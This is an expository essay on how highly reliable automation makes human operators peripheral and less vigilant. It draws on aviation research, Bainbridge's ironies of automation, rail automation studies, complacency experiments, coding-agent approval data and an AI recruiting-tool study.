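# How reliable automation makes human operators peripheral, and how unexpected failures erode their trust

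## What it means for an operator to become peripheral

Peripheralisation occurs when automation distances operators from the essential workings of a system they are still responsible for. The term comes from research on aircraft cockpits, and pilots in cruise are a clear example. On a long flight, the autopilot holds height and heading, a flight management computer follows the route, and other computers manage the fuel, hydraulics and cabin air. The two pilots answer the radio, glance over the displays and wait. If something goes wrong, they are responsible for all of these systems, including those they have not touched since takeoff.

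*Aviation Safety/Automation Program Conference* (Morello, 1990) collects slides and notes from manufacturers' presentations on automated cockpits to a NASA audience. In it, Paul Oldale of Douglas Aircraft wrote that all system functions on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, a long-haul airliner that entered service around 1991, require little input from the crew, from preflight to shutdown. When the overhead panel is correctly set for flight, every light on it is out. The crew must still perform irreversible steps by hand, such as shutting down an engine or dumping fuel. Keith Pischke of Honeywell, which supplied much of the electronics, ended his talk on the same aircraft by reminding the audience that the pilot is "ultimately responsible" for its safety and must be able to do his job. Boeing's speaker listed problems with automation, including boredom, poorer understanding among crews, and overuse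 that erodes their ability to fall back on manual flying.

### Where the idea comes from

Satchell (1993), in *Cockpit Monitoring and Alerting Systems*, calls people on the flight deck peripheral when new technology has distanced them from essential flight processes. He credits the idea to a 1988 work by Norman, Billings, Nagel, Palmer, Wiener and Woods, specialists in how people work with aircraft systems. He argues that airlines need the technology for economic reasons, but that much of it is not accessible to the crew. Part of the process "may stem" from design that neglects human needs, he writes, and he proposes a loss of vigilance as an important link between peripheralisation and error.

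In August 1988, NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry held a workshop in California on the good and bad effects of automation on flight crews. Norman and Orlady (1989) published the proceedings as *Flight deck automation*. *Cockpit Automation* (1985) had already suggested that the reliability of the equipment "may be part of the problem".

A US presidential task force of 1981 compared a newer, more automated version of the DC-9 airliner with an older one. It found that the number of the pilot's tasks had changed but not their nature, and concluded that "the role of the pilot is unchanged" (quoted in Billings, 1991, *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*). NASA later described an "inadvertent change in the pilot's role", which FlightGlobal traces to the spread of digital automation. Manufacturers had wanted lower workload, more accurate flight and wide-bodied aircraft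 without a flight engineer (the third crew member, who ran the aircraft's systems), and the change in pilots' daily work was a side effect. The task force and NASA could both be right, because pilots could still command the aircraft while spending the flight differently.

The cause is also disputed. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, blames "inappropriate feedback and interaction", not "overautomation", in the full title of his paper *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989). If he is right, a pilot could do very little and still stay close to the process, provided that the machine kept showing what it was doing. But better displays will help less if the cause is the pilot's inactivity itself.

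### The terms, worked through on a fuel system

Many of the arguments about peripheral operators depend on distinctions between words that people often use interchangeably. An airliner's fuel system illustrates these distinctions. The aircraft carries fuel in both wings, and the two sides have to stay roughly in balance. On older aircraft, a flight engineer watched the gauges and worked the pumps and valves. On the MD-11, a computer balances the wing tanks, moves fuel to and from the tail to adjust the centre of gravity, and circulates the fuel to keep it from freezing.

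The captain exercises supervisory control over this computer, which means she sets its goals, watches it, and steps in when needed. Researchers divide such work into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from the experience. In cruise on a normal day, she does little besides monitoring. Control is also traded rather than shared, so either the computer or the captain balances the fuel at any given time. A takeover occurs when the task passes from the computer back to her.

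Degree of automation describes how much of the sensing, analysing, deciding and acting the machine does, and with how much authority. At a low degree, gauges show the quantity in each tank and a human does everything else. With more automation, a computer compares the tanks and lights a warning. With more still, it works out which valve to open and recommends this to the crew. At a high degree, it opens the valve itself, and the crew find out only if they look at a display. Authority can vary even when the functions stay the same. A computer that waits for the captain's consent has less authority than one that acts unless she objects.

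Reliability is the share of cases in which the automation does its task correctly. Slides from a 2021 National Academies event define it as *r* = 1 − *p*(f), where *p*(f) is the probability of failure. In a hypothetical case where the fuel computer keeps the wings in balance on 999 out of 1,000 flights, *p*(f) is 0.001 and *r* is 0.999. Reliability is separate from the degree of automation, so a simple warning light can be almost perfectly reliable while a computer that runs the whole fuel system is unreliable.

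Trust and reliance are the two concepts people most often confuse. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on trust between people and trust in machines, and found that other writers had defined trust variously as an expectation, a willingness to act, and a form of behaviour. They defined it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve his or her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour that trust can lead to. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow.

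A captain's trust is her expectation that the computer will keep the fuel balanced between the wings, and her reliance is leaving the valves alone. She can have one without the other. She may trust the computer and still balance the fuel by hand, because switching the automatic system on takes more effort than it saves. Or she may distrust it and leave it running because a thunderstorm takes all her attention. To measure both trust and reliance, an experiment therefore has to ask operators about their trust as well as record what they do.

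Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. In Lee and See's terms, a captain who trusts the computer more than its capabilities warrant overtrusts it, and one who trusts it less than they warrant distrusts it. Overtrust leads to misuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. A captain may sensibly trust the fuel computer to balance the wings but not to detect a leak.

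Good calibration is hard to acquire from experience alone when the machine is very reliable. With the invented figures, a captain who makes 500 flights with a computer that fails on one flight in 1,000 has about a 61 per cent chance of never seeing it fail (0.999 to the power 500, if failures are independent). She could not then tell from her own flights whether its reliability is 0.999 or 1.

The last term, locus of control, has two unrelated meanings. In personality psychology, it is the degree to which someone believes that their own actions, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens. In the design of automated systems, it is the place where decisions are made and where someone can still change them. A very self-assured pilot may have a strongly internal locus of control in the first sense but fly an aircraft whose locus of control, in the second sense, is inside a computer.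 Peripheralisation concerns the second sense. *A Philosophy of Automation*, a paper on piloting aircraft, refers to this sense when it insists that designers must not automate critical decisions away from a commander's control. An editorial in Flight International makes the same demand: "The captain is still the captain; computers and crew still report to him".

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic explanation of why a person with less to do would be worse at the little that remains. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, focused mainly on process plants in the five-page paper, with some examples from the flight deck.

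An operator's peripheral role begins with the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to eliminate him. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. Bainbridge remarks in "Ironies of Automation" that people who have collected figures on this are reluctant to publish them. Designers can also automate only what they can think how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, and designers often give little thought to supporting him in them.

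The operator's remaining tasks are to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, to take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new setting with very few actions, and the output moves smoothly to the new level. An inexperienced operator overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to do and when, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. When he has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so it needs unusual actions from someone more skilled than average.

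Taking over also requires knowledge, of which Bainbridge describes two kinds. One is a long-term understanding of how the process behaves, which lets an operator work out a response to a situation nobody foresaw. People recall this knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they develop it by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching without practice does not replace it. She feared that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

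Aviation offers a small example of how this can happen. Air Facts Journal's *On automation and airmanship* (2020) describes an instructor who drew an air-conditioning unit piece by piece so that new pilots would understand what the readings on its temperature gauge meant. Designers then removed the gauge so that the aircraft could fly without a flight engineer. Ground school also taught less, since the automation would now report everything the crew needed to know. Each step was reasonable given the one before it, but the crew ended up knowing less about a machine they were still responsible for.

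The other kind of knowledge is about the current state of the process. An operator in manual control keeps a running picture of the process in his head, made up of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must take over quickly from an automatic system doesn't have that time and has to make decisions with minimal information.

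Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to impossible, although it looks like the easier half of the job. People cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Even an operator who never tired could not check in real time that the computer was following its rules correctly, because it was installed to make certain decisions faster than a person can and to take more into account. The operator can at most judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make those decisions in the first place, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them. Automatic control can also hide a fault from the operator by compensating for it until the process is beyond saving.

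She concludes that automation paradoxically gives the operator a task that only someone already in control of the process could perform. The most successful automated systems, which seldom need a human, may therefore require the greatest investment in operator training, because ordinary work no longer provides any practice. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that an audience member at one of its events made the same complaint, saying that the industry expects crews to rescue a malfunctioning aircraft by hand but normally requires them to use automation from takeoff until a few minutes before landing.

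Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own and based her case on reasoning and older studies of process operators. Her argument applies most strongly where a process has to keep going, as an aircraft in the air does, and a failure leaves a person just enough time to intervene. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system can do it automatically and nobody needs to take over. Where a failure unfolds within a few seconds and without warning, even an operator who understood the state of the plant perfectly would be too slow, so only a reliable automatic response will work.

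Some of the evidence she cites favors automation. In one set of studies, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but in a busy cockpit simulator overall performance was better with an autopilot. In another, pilots flying on autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal and more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think. Billings also found that US accident rates had stayed level or fallen after ten years of highly automated two-pilot aircraft, but he was troubled by a new class among those accidents, which arose from the interaction between crews and their automation. Earlier, Wiener and Curry, in *Flight-deck automation* (1980), had credited the technology with better performance and safety but listed loss of proficiency among its drawbacks.

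### From less work to less trust

The full account of the peripheral operator is a chain of four empirical claims. Reliable automation leaves the operator less work, so the operator pays less attention and then takes over badly when the automation fails. That bad experience destroys trust, perhaps more of it than the fault deserves. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence: a count of tasks before and after automation, a record of how often operators check the machine, the speed and quality of their takeovers, and a measure of trust before and after a failure. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next, since a pilot with little to do may still watch closely.

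In Bainbridge's argument, lack of practice also weakens operators' manual skill, whether or not they are paying attention, so a poor takeover does not by itself prove that their minds had wandered.

She says least about the link to trust. She mentions it mainly as a warning that designers should not deliberately make the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators will then stop trusting it. That claim is about failures in general. A further hypothesis is that the same failure reduces trust more in an operator who had become peripheral than in one who was still central to the process, and this could be false even if every earlier link holds.

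## How reliable automation takes work away from the operator

Automation took over the pilot's job in stages, beginning with the work that needed the most frequent corrections. Billings describes that job as a set of nested control loops. In each loop, the pilot or a machine compares what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing, makes a correction and checks again. The inner loop keeps the aircraft steady and needs small corrections almost constantly. The intermediate loop holds a heading or height, or follows a radio beam towards the runway. The outer loop follows the plan for the whole flight and may need no correction for long stretches.

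### From flying the aircraft to managing it

A pilot without automation works in all three loops at once. The autopilot on Wiley Post's 1933 solo flight around the world took over the inner loop, holding the aircraft steady in pitch, roll and yaw. Pilots with early autopilots no longer had to correct for every gust, but they frequently had to reset the gyroscope that sensed direction against the magnetic compass, because it drifted.

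Later autopilots took over the intermediate loop, working out how far to bank or pitch to achieve the heading, height or rate of climb the pilot selects. The pilot no longer steers, but has to choose among several modes and remember which one is active. In November 1979, an Aeromexico DC-10 climbed away from Frankfurt with its autopilot quite possibly set to hold a rate of climb rather than an airspeed. The aircraft lost speed as it climbed and stalled at 29,800 feet. The crew recovered and flew on to their destination, where parts of the tail were found to be missing.

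Flight management computers then took over much of the outer loop. Before departure the crew type in the route as a list of waypoints, and the computer directs the autopilot from one to the next. The crew no longer have to work out the next heading, but they have to type the waypoints correctly, check them, and change them whenever air traffic control asks for something different. A slip in the inner loop is obvious at once because the aircraft tilts, while a mistyped waypoint may have no effect for hours. Billings cites a near-collision over the Atlantic between a Delta airliner and a Continental DC-10, which happened because the Delta crew had made an incorrect entry before takeoff.

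Billings uses the term "management by consent" for automation that must wait for the pilot's approval, as the Airbus A320 does before it begins a programmed descent from cruise. A flight management computer can also carry out an entire flight under "management by exception", in which it goes ahead unless the pilot objects. Billings thought asking for consent might keep pilots involved, but worried that they would come to give it without thinking.

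### Less work for some, more for others

With each step outward, the pilot had to act less often but know more, including how the automation itself worked. Billings concluded from field studies that, as a result, automation reduces the pilot's already low workload in cruise and can increase the already high workload during climbs and descents near busy airports.

For example, when the runway changes late, a pilot flying by hand turns towards the new one, but a pilot using the flight management computer may have to look down and retype part of the approach just when there is most to watch outside. Many pilots find it quicker to drop back to a simpler autopilot mode, but they lose some of the computer's protection against error. Billings was unsure whether automation has to work this way. Designers might have automated the wrong tasks, or they might have chosen the right ones and given pilots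 a clumsy way of controlling them.

On railways, automation can reduce one group's work while adding to another's. Automatic train operation is well established on self-contained metros. London's Victoria line opened with it in 1968, according to Bickell's *Automation in railway control*. Main lines are harder to automate. For the Thameslink route through central London, planners intended drivers to have four driving modes, from fully automatic to proceeding on sight, and to be ready to switch between them at any moment.

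Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, predicted how drivers' work would change if main-line trains in northern Sweden moved from manual driving to Grade of Automation 2, in which the system drives between stations while a driver stays in the cab. They listed all of drivers' current tasks on one line and used earlier research to work out what would change. The system would take over acceleration, speed control, normal braking and stopping at stations. The driver would watch the system's status, switch it on and off, and take over where automatic driving is not allowed. If the driver failed to take over there, the emergency brakes would come on. The driver would make fewer decisions, but more of them would concern safety. These predictions come from a desk study, and the researchers say they still need to check them against real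 operations.

Dressler and colleagues also report a simulation in the Netherlands with seven train drivers, 13 traffic controllers and six network controllers. Traffic controllers set routes for trains, while network controllers reschedule or cancel them. Each team dealt with a set of delays and then a disruption, first with ordinary trains and later with automatic ones. After each session, participants rated their workload from 1 to 7.

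With delayed trains, the traffic controllers' average rating rose from 2.8 under manual driving to 3.6 under automatic driving, and the network controllers' rose from 2.2 to 3.3. In the disruption, the researchers found no statistically significant difference. The rise with delayed trains came partly from a mismatch in procedures. Dutch traffic controllers normally deal with a delay locally, without changing the planned times. Automatic trains follow the planned times, so network controllers had to change the plan.

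Participants said the automatic sessions were easier in one respect, because they already knew the scenarios. This practice should have lowered their ratings, which makes the increase more convincing. However, the simulated traffic system was unfinished and did not help controllers detect or resolve conflicts between trains. As with Billings's pilots, some of the extra work may have come from poor design and could disappear in a better system.

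The evidence that the drivers had too little to do is weaker. Their average rating in the delay scenario fell only from 3.3 to 3.0, and the second figure came from just three drivers. In discussions afterwards, drivers named lower workload and boredom as risks of automatic driving. Some said they might leave the profession if they had to use it all the time. A few also wanted the display to show when the system planned to brake, since they expected to take the blame for its errors.

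### How rare interventions become

If an operator's main task is to step in when the automation fails, more reliable automation leaves the operator less to do. In a hypothetical control room, a computer makes *N* = 400 decisions per shift and an operator corrects every wrong one. If the computer's reliability is *r*, the expected number of interventions per shift is *N* × (1 − *r*). The table assumes that failures are independent and that the operator works 200 shifts a year.

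| Reliability | Interventions per shift | Interventions per year | Chance of a shift with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 8,000 | practically zero |
| 99% | 4 | 800 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 (one in 2.5 shifts) | 80 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 (one in 25 shifts) | 8 | 96% |

At 90 per cent reliability, an operator on an eight-hour shift steps in every 12 minutes on average and is plainly still part of the process. At 99 per cent, the average gap is two hours. At 99.9 per cent, most shifts pass without any intervention, and at 99.99 per cent, almost all do. If the eight faults a year at that last level are spread over ten kinds, the operator meets each kind less than once a year on average and has little chance to stay in practice.

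The work of checking does not fall in the same way. If the computer gives no warning when it is wrong, the operator has to check every decision to find the bad ones. At 30 seconds each, checking all 400 decisions takes three hours and 20 minutes per shift, whatever the computer's reliability. At 90 per cent reliability, the operator finds an average of one fault for every five minutes of checking. At 99.99 per cent, finding one takes about 83 hours.

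Reliable automation leaves an operator idle only if the employer does not fill the freed time by adding work or cutting staff. If the computer makes 4,000 decisions per shift instead of 400, an operator with a 99 per cent reliable system must again intervene 40 times. Billings notes that without a flight engineer on board, each pilot may have more to do when several things fail at once.

### When the backup becomes the main safeguard

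Reliability can also remove work that designers never meant to automate. Airliners carry devices that warn the crew if they have missed something. An altitude alerter signals when the aircraft approaches the height the crew selected, and again if it strays from it. A configuration warning sounds if the crew begin to take off with the wings set up wrongly. Both were meant to back up the pilots' own checks, but Billings inferred from incident reports that pilots had come to use them as their first line of defence after long periods of dependable service.

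A change in US rules showed how much some pilots had come to rely on the altitude alerter. Pilots had complained about how often it sounded, so the Federal Aviation Administration allowed aircraft to signal the approach to a selected altitude with a light alone. Pilots were still supposed to watch the altimeter, but some who were used to the sound missed their altitudes because they no longer heard it.

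Failures of the configuration warning had worse consequences. Flaps and slats are surfaces that extend from the wing to give enough lift at low speed, and crews have a checklist to make sure they are out before takeoff. In August 1987, a Northwest airliner took off from Detroit with both retracted. The warning did not sound, and the crash killed 154 people. A year later, a Delta Boeing 727 crashed at Dallas–Fort Worth in the same condition after its warning also failed, killing 14.

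Two safeguards can protect less than they seem to when one of them is a person who gets used to the other. Suppose that a crew forget the flaps on one flight in 10,000 and that the warning fails on one flight in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both happen on one flight in 10 million. If the crew get used to the warning and forget ten times as often, both happen on one flight in a million, even though the warning works as well as before. The crew are unlikely to notice the change, because the warning still catches 999 of every 1,000 slips.

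Billings says only that reliance on the warnings "may have affected" the two crews, and the accidents have other possible explanations. At Dallas, investigators pointed to long cockpit conversations unrelated to the flight, which could have distracted a crew even without a warning system. The altitude alerter is better evidence of reliance, because pilots' performance changed when the sound went away.

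### What very low demand does to attention

*Staying in Control* (Young, 2024) describes malleable attentional resources theory, which Young and Stanton proposed in 2002. The theory holds that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when demand is low. Traditional theories treat this capacity as fixed, so whatever an easy task doesn't use stays available for an emergency. If capacity shrinks instead, an operator with little to do may not have enough attention for a sudden failure that they could normally handle.

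Young distinguishes this state, mental underload, from boredom and from doing nothing. The task still needs continuous attention, but very little of it. He also separates underload from overtrust, since an operator could doubt the machine and still be underloaded. One of his examples is London's Central line, where driving is largely automated and the operator opens and closes the doors and checks the platform on a screen. In 2018 an operator failed to notice a passenger's bag caught in the doors, and the train dragged the passenger, who survived, along the platform. Another example is the 2016 tram crash in Croydon, which killed seven people. It followed a long straight section of track that needed very little from the driver. Young links underload mainly to automation, but a dull enough route can apparently cause it too.

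To measure attentional capacity, Young gave people in a driving simulator a second task to do whenever driving left them time. They looked at pairs of rotated figures and pressed a button to say whether they were the same, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. If capacity is fixed, a driver who spends three times as long looking at the figures should answer about three times as many pairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver steering by hand looks at the figures for 10 seconds and answers five pairs. With automation, the driver looks for 30 seconds but answers only nine. The rate has dropped from one answer every two seconds to fewer than one every three, and on Young's theory the drop reflects reduced capacity.

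Drivers might also answer more slowly because they are in no hurry, so the measure is not conclusive. In Young's analysis, capacity falls within about the first minute of low demand. If he is right, small gains in already high reliability should matter less than the difference in intervention rates suggests. Even the operator who steps in every 12 minutes would spend most of that time with reduced attention, unless something else in the job kept demand up.

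Young also tested what happens when the automation fails. In one condition, adaptive cruise control managed only the car's speed and its distance from the car in front, and in the other, the automation also steered. The car in front slowed down, the automation did not respond, and the driver had to notice and brake. Young reports that skilled drivers coped better and that less experienced drivers were more likely to crash, though he gives no figures. He attributes the difference to a braking reflex that experienced drivers have built up over years and can use with little attention.

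That result fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because experienced drivers would probably brake sooner even if attentional capacity never shrank. A stronger test would compare equally skilled drivers facing the same failure after different amounts of automation. It would also record whether they were looking at the road, since a driver could react slowly because of reduced capacity or because of looking elsewhere.

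### From approving to interrupting

Software developers are going through a similar change with coding agents, programs that write and run code to reach a goal the user has set. The AI company Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A user can approve the agent's actions one at a time (management by consent, in Billings's terms) or let the agent act without asking and interrupt if something looks wrong (management by exception).

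A study that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that users of Claude Code more often let the agent approve all its own actions as they gain experience. According to Blockchain News, new users do so in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. The longest stretches of independent work have also grown. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, the top users let the agent run for more than 40 minutes.

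Experienced users, however, interrupt the agent more often than new users do, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent, according to Blockchain News. They may watch more closely, or know better when something is going wrong. But a user who approves every step can stop a bad action by refusing permission, while a user who has given permission in advance can only interrupt. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals, and total intervention could have stayed the same or fallen.

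Anthropic's study interprets the gradual change as growing trust. It also offers a more mundane explanation, which appears in The Greek Courier's repost, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Claude Code's default settings at the time made users approve each action by hand, so some users may only have been adjusting the product to suit how they had always wanted to work. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation from the start.

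Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that on several plans the agent now works by default without a manual review of each step. The company points out that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests, and suggests that manual review can become a habit. This is close to the perfunctory consent that Billings worried about in 1991. But the approval rate alone cannot show that users approved requests out of habit, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if that many were harmless. We would also need to know how many of the harmful requests users refused.

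Fewer approvals do not necessarily mean less work overall. Anthropic says that among its business customers, users of auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are sets of changes a developer proposes to a shared body of code. These users chose to adopt the feature, so they may have been more productive anyway. But if a colleague reads every pull request before accepting it, that colleague has 25 per cent more to read, unless each one is shorter. The share containing mistakes would have to fall by a fifth to keep the number of faulty pull requests the same. The reviewer, like the Dutch network controllers, has more decisions to make, even though the developer who started the agent has fewer.

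## Why operators watch reliable automation less closely

Operators with little to do have time to watch the machine, but in experiments, people who supervise reliable automation often don't keep watching it, and they miss faults as a result. Researchers call this complacency, which means checking automation less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. By that definition, a missed fault doesn't prove complacency, because even an operator who checks often enough will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something breaks.

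There are three main explanations for why operators check less. Watching for something that rarely happens is tiring, so attention may fade during a long watch. Operators usually have other work too, and may give it the attention the machine doesn't seem to need. Or they may have judged, sensibly, that a machine that almost never fails isn't worth checking often.

Each explanation predicts something different. If attention fades over time, operators should monitor less well the longer they watch, even with nothing else to do. If other work takes their attention, their monitoring should recover when that work stops. If they are sensibly judging how much checking is needed, they should check less when faults are rarer and more when a missed fault would do more harm, whether they are fresh or tired.

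### Attention that fades

Satchell blamed the errors of peripheral crews on a loss of vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events, which he thought was vulnerable to stress. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman summarise research showing that sustained attention takes a lot of effort and is itself stressful. People's performance can drop after only 15 minutes, half the limit Bainbridge gave.

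People cope by taking mental breaks. Mumaw and Billman describe a 2015 study by Casner and Schooler, who found that pilots who were meant to be monitoring sometimes thought about something else. The pilots seemed to have some control over this, and could hold off daydreaming when they expected a short, important period of monitoring. This fits poorly with the idea that vigilance simply runs out. But such control would probably help little during a long cruise, when a fault could come at any time and the pilot has no short period to prepare for.

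Fading attention is hard to observe because pilots can look at a display without paying attention to it. In another study that Mumaw and Billman describe, researchers put a Boeing 747-400's automation into a mode that would stop the aircraft from descending at the planned point. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure the correct mode was on in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the display showing the wrong mode and did nothing. Some may not have understood what the mode would do, so their inaction wasn't necessarily a lapse of attention. Still, anyone counting glances would have concluded that all nine were monitoring properly. The crew of Spanair flight 5022 made a similar error, with worse consequences, when they visually checked the flaps before takeoff and missed that the setting was wrong.

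### Attention that goes to other work

Much of the later research builds on the experiments that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants had to notice the malfunctions it missed.

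For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant rate were much worse at noticing the automation's failures than those with the changing rate.

Parasuraman and colleagues also had people monitor the systems with no other task to do. These people noticed failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. If monotony had been the main problem, they should have done worse than the people with three tasks, because they had less to keep them alert. This suggests that people missed failures mainly because other tasks competed for their attention, at least over sessions of this length.

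The rarity of faults doesn't explain the difference between steady and changing automation either. Automation that spends half its time at the low level and half at the high level misses about as many malfunctions as the two steady kinds do on average, so participants with changing automation had about as many failures to find. Yet they found more of them. Perhaps they kept looking because they had seen the automation get worse and knew it could happen again.

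Accident records also show crews turning to other work. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US industry and government group, analysed 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost track of what their aircraft was doing. According to Mumaw and Billman, the crew's attention had moved away from the flight path beforehand in all 18, sometimes because a pilot had chosen to do something else, such as paperwork. But the team chose these events because something had gone wrong. We can't tell how much paperwork adds to the danger without knowing how often crews do it safely in cruise.

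*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) made the test more realistic by having the automation fail only once, in either the first or last 10 minutes of a 30-minute session. Each participant had a simple monitoring task, a complex one, or the complex one along with other work.

More people caught the early failure than the late one when they had the simple task, or when they combined the complex task with other work. People who had only the complex task caught early and late failures equally well. The simple task may have been dull enough for attention to fade, while people with several tasks may have gradually stopped looking at the one that seemed to need no attention. The complex task on its own may have been interesting enough to hold attention. If so, either monotony or competing work can cause the decline on its own.

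### When faults are very rare

The automation in laboratory experiments usually fails far more often than the equipment in an airliner, because researchers need enough failures to count. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tried to make conditions more realistic. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people would notice a single automation failure over three sessions.

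Bailey and Scerbo concluded that realistic levels of reliability "severely impaired" people's ability to monitor. As reliability went up, trust rose and monitoring got worse. People also monitored less well as they gained experience with the system, and when the monitoring task demanded more thought.

Those last two results might not be directly connected, since reliability could raise trust and reduce checking separately. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, from which the paper grew, offers some evidence of a link. People who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, monitored worse overall. But this is a correlation, and people who use automation a lot may differ in other ways. According to *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation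 Trust and Attention*, a paper in NASA's archive, findings on how trust affects where people look are scarce.

*Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) reports how often people detected the errors of automation that almost never fails. Seventy-three people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation missed one target and raised one false alarm. Only 34 per cent of participants correctly identified the miss, while 67 per cent identified the false alarm. Operators can catch a miss only if they are already checking, because nothing prompts them to look as a false alarm does.

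In their research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found complacency among experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that both groups were prone to automation bias, a related problem in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or fail to act because it gave no warning. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias.

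Mica Endsley, who studies how operators keep track of what a system is doing, calls this the "automation conundrum". *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos et al., 2025) uses the term in discussing how people oversee autonomous systems. The term leaves open whether operators are making a mistake, and they may be right to check a nearly perfect machine less often than a bad one.

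### Recruiters with better and worse advice

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School tested whether people put in less effort when they know that a machine is good. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and choose whom to interview for a software engineering job, based only on mathematical ability. The résumés came from an international survey that had also tested people's maths, so he could tell whether each decision was right.

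Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters a perfect AI tool, a good one, a less good one or none, and told them which kind they had. The good tool was right in about 85 per cent of cases and the less good one in about 75 per cent. Recruiters with the less good tool spent more time and effort on each résumé, were less likely to accept its recommendation automatically, and got better at working with it. He also reports that they made more accurate decisions than recruiters with the good tool, and that experienced recruiters accounted for these effects.

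Fatigue probably doesn't explain the difference in effort, because both groups had the same number of résumés to read and were randomly assigned their tools. The recruiters seem to have responded to what they were told about their tool's quality. That makes the experiment better evidence of a deliberate response to reliability than the flight simulations, in which people were getting tired while they learned how good the automation was.

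The evidence that the good tool led to worse decisions is much weaker. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time with no AI, 75.4 per cent with the less good tool and 74.4 per cent with the good one. The gap between the two tools is one percentage point, or less than half a résumé per recruiter.

Recruiters with the good tool would have scored about 85 per cent if they had always followed its advice. They scored 74.4 per cent, so they must have rejected its correct advice on at least one résumé in 10. They put in less effort than the other group but still overruled the tool often, mostly making the results worse. Collins thinks that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

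Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two tools differed in more than the percentages. One had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", so we can't tell which words mattered. The clearest difference in decision quality appeared when recruiters rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and it was barely statistically significant. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

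Dell'Acqua also built a mathematical model of why a better machine could lead to worse decisions. A recruiter sees the machine's signal and works out the probability that a candidate is good. A right decision is worth 1. The recruiter can accept the machine's recommendation for free or investigate personally, which always gives the right answer but costs *C*. Investigating is worthwhile only if the probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. A more precise machine pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so fewer candidates fall in that range.

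Suppose that *C* is 0.1 and that half of the candidates are good (both numbers are invented). The model then gives these results:

| Accuracy of the machine alone | Verdicts the recruiter accepts unchecked | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 96.9% | 90% | 0.7% |

Raising the machine's accuracy from 75 to 87.5 per cent makes the final decisions slightly worse, because the recruiter investigates half as many candidates. Decisions improve again when the machine is more accurate still. At 87.5 per cent, the recruiter values the saved effort more than avoiding the extra mistakes, so investigating less isn't careless. An employer who is harmed by the mistakes but doesn't do the investigating may disagree.

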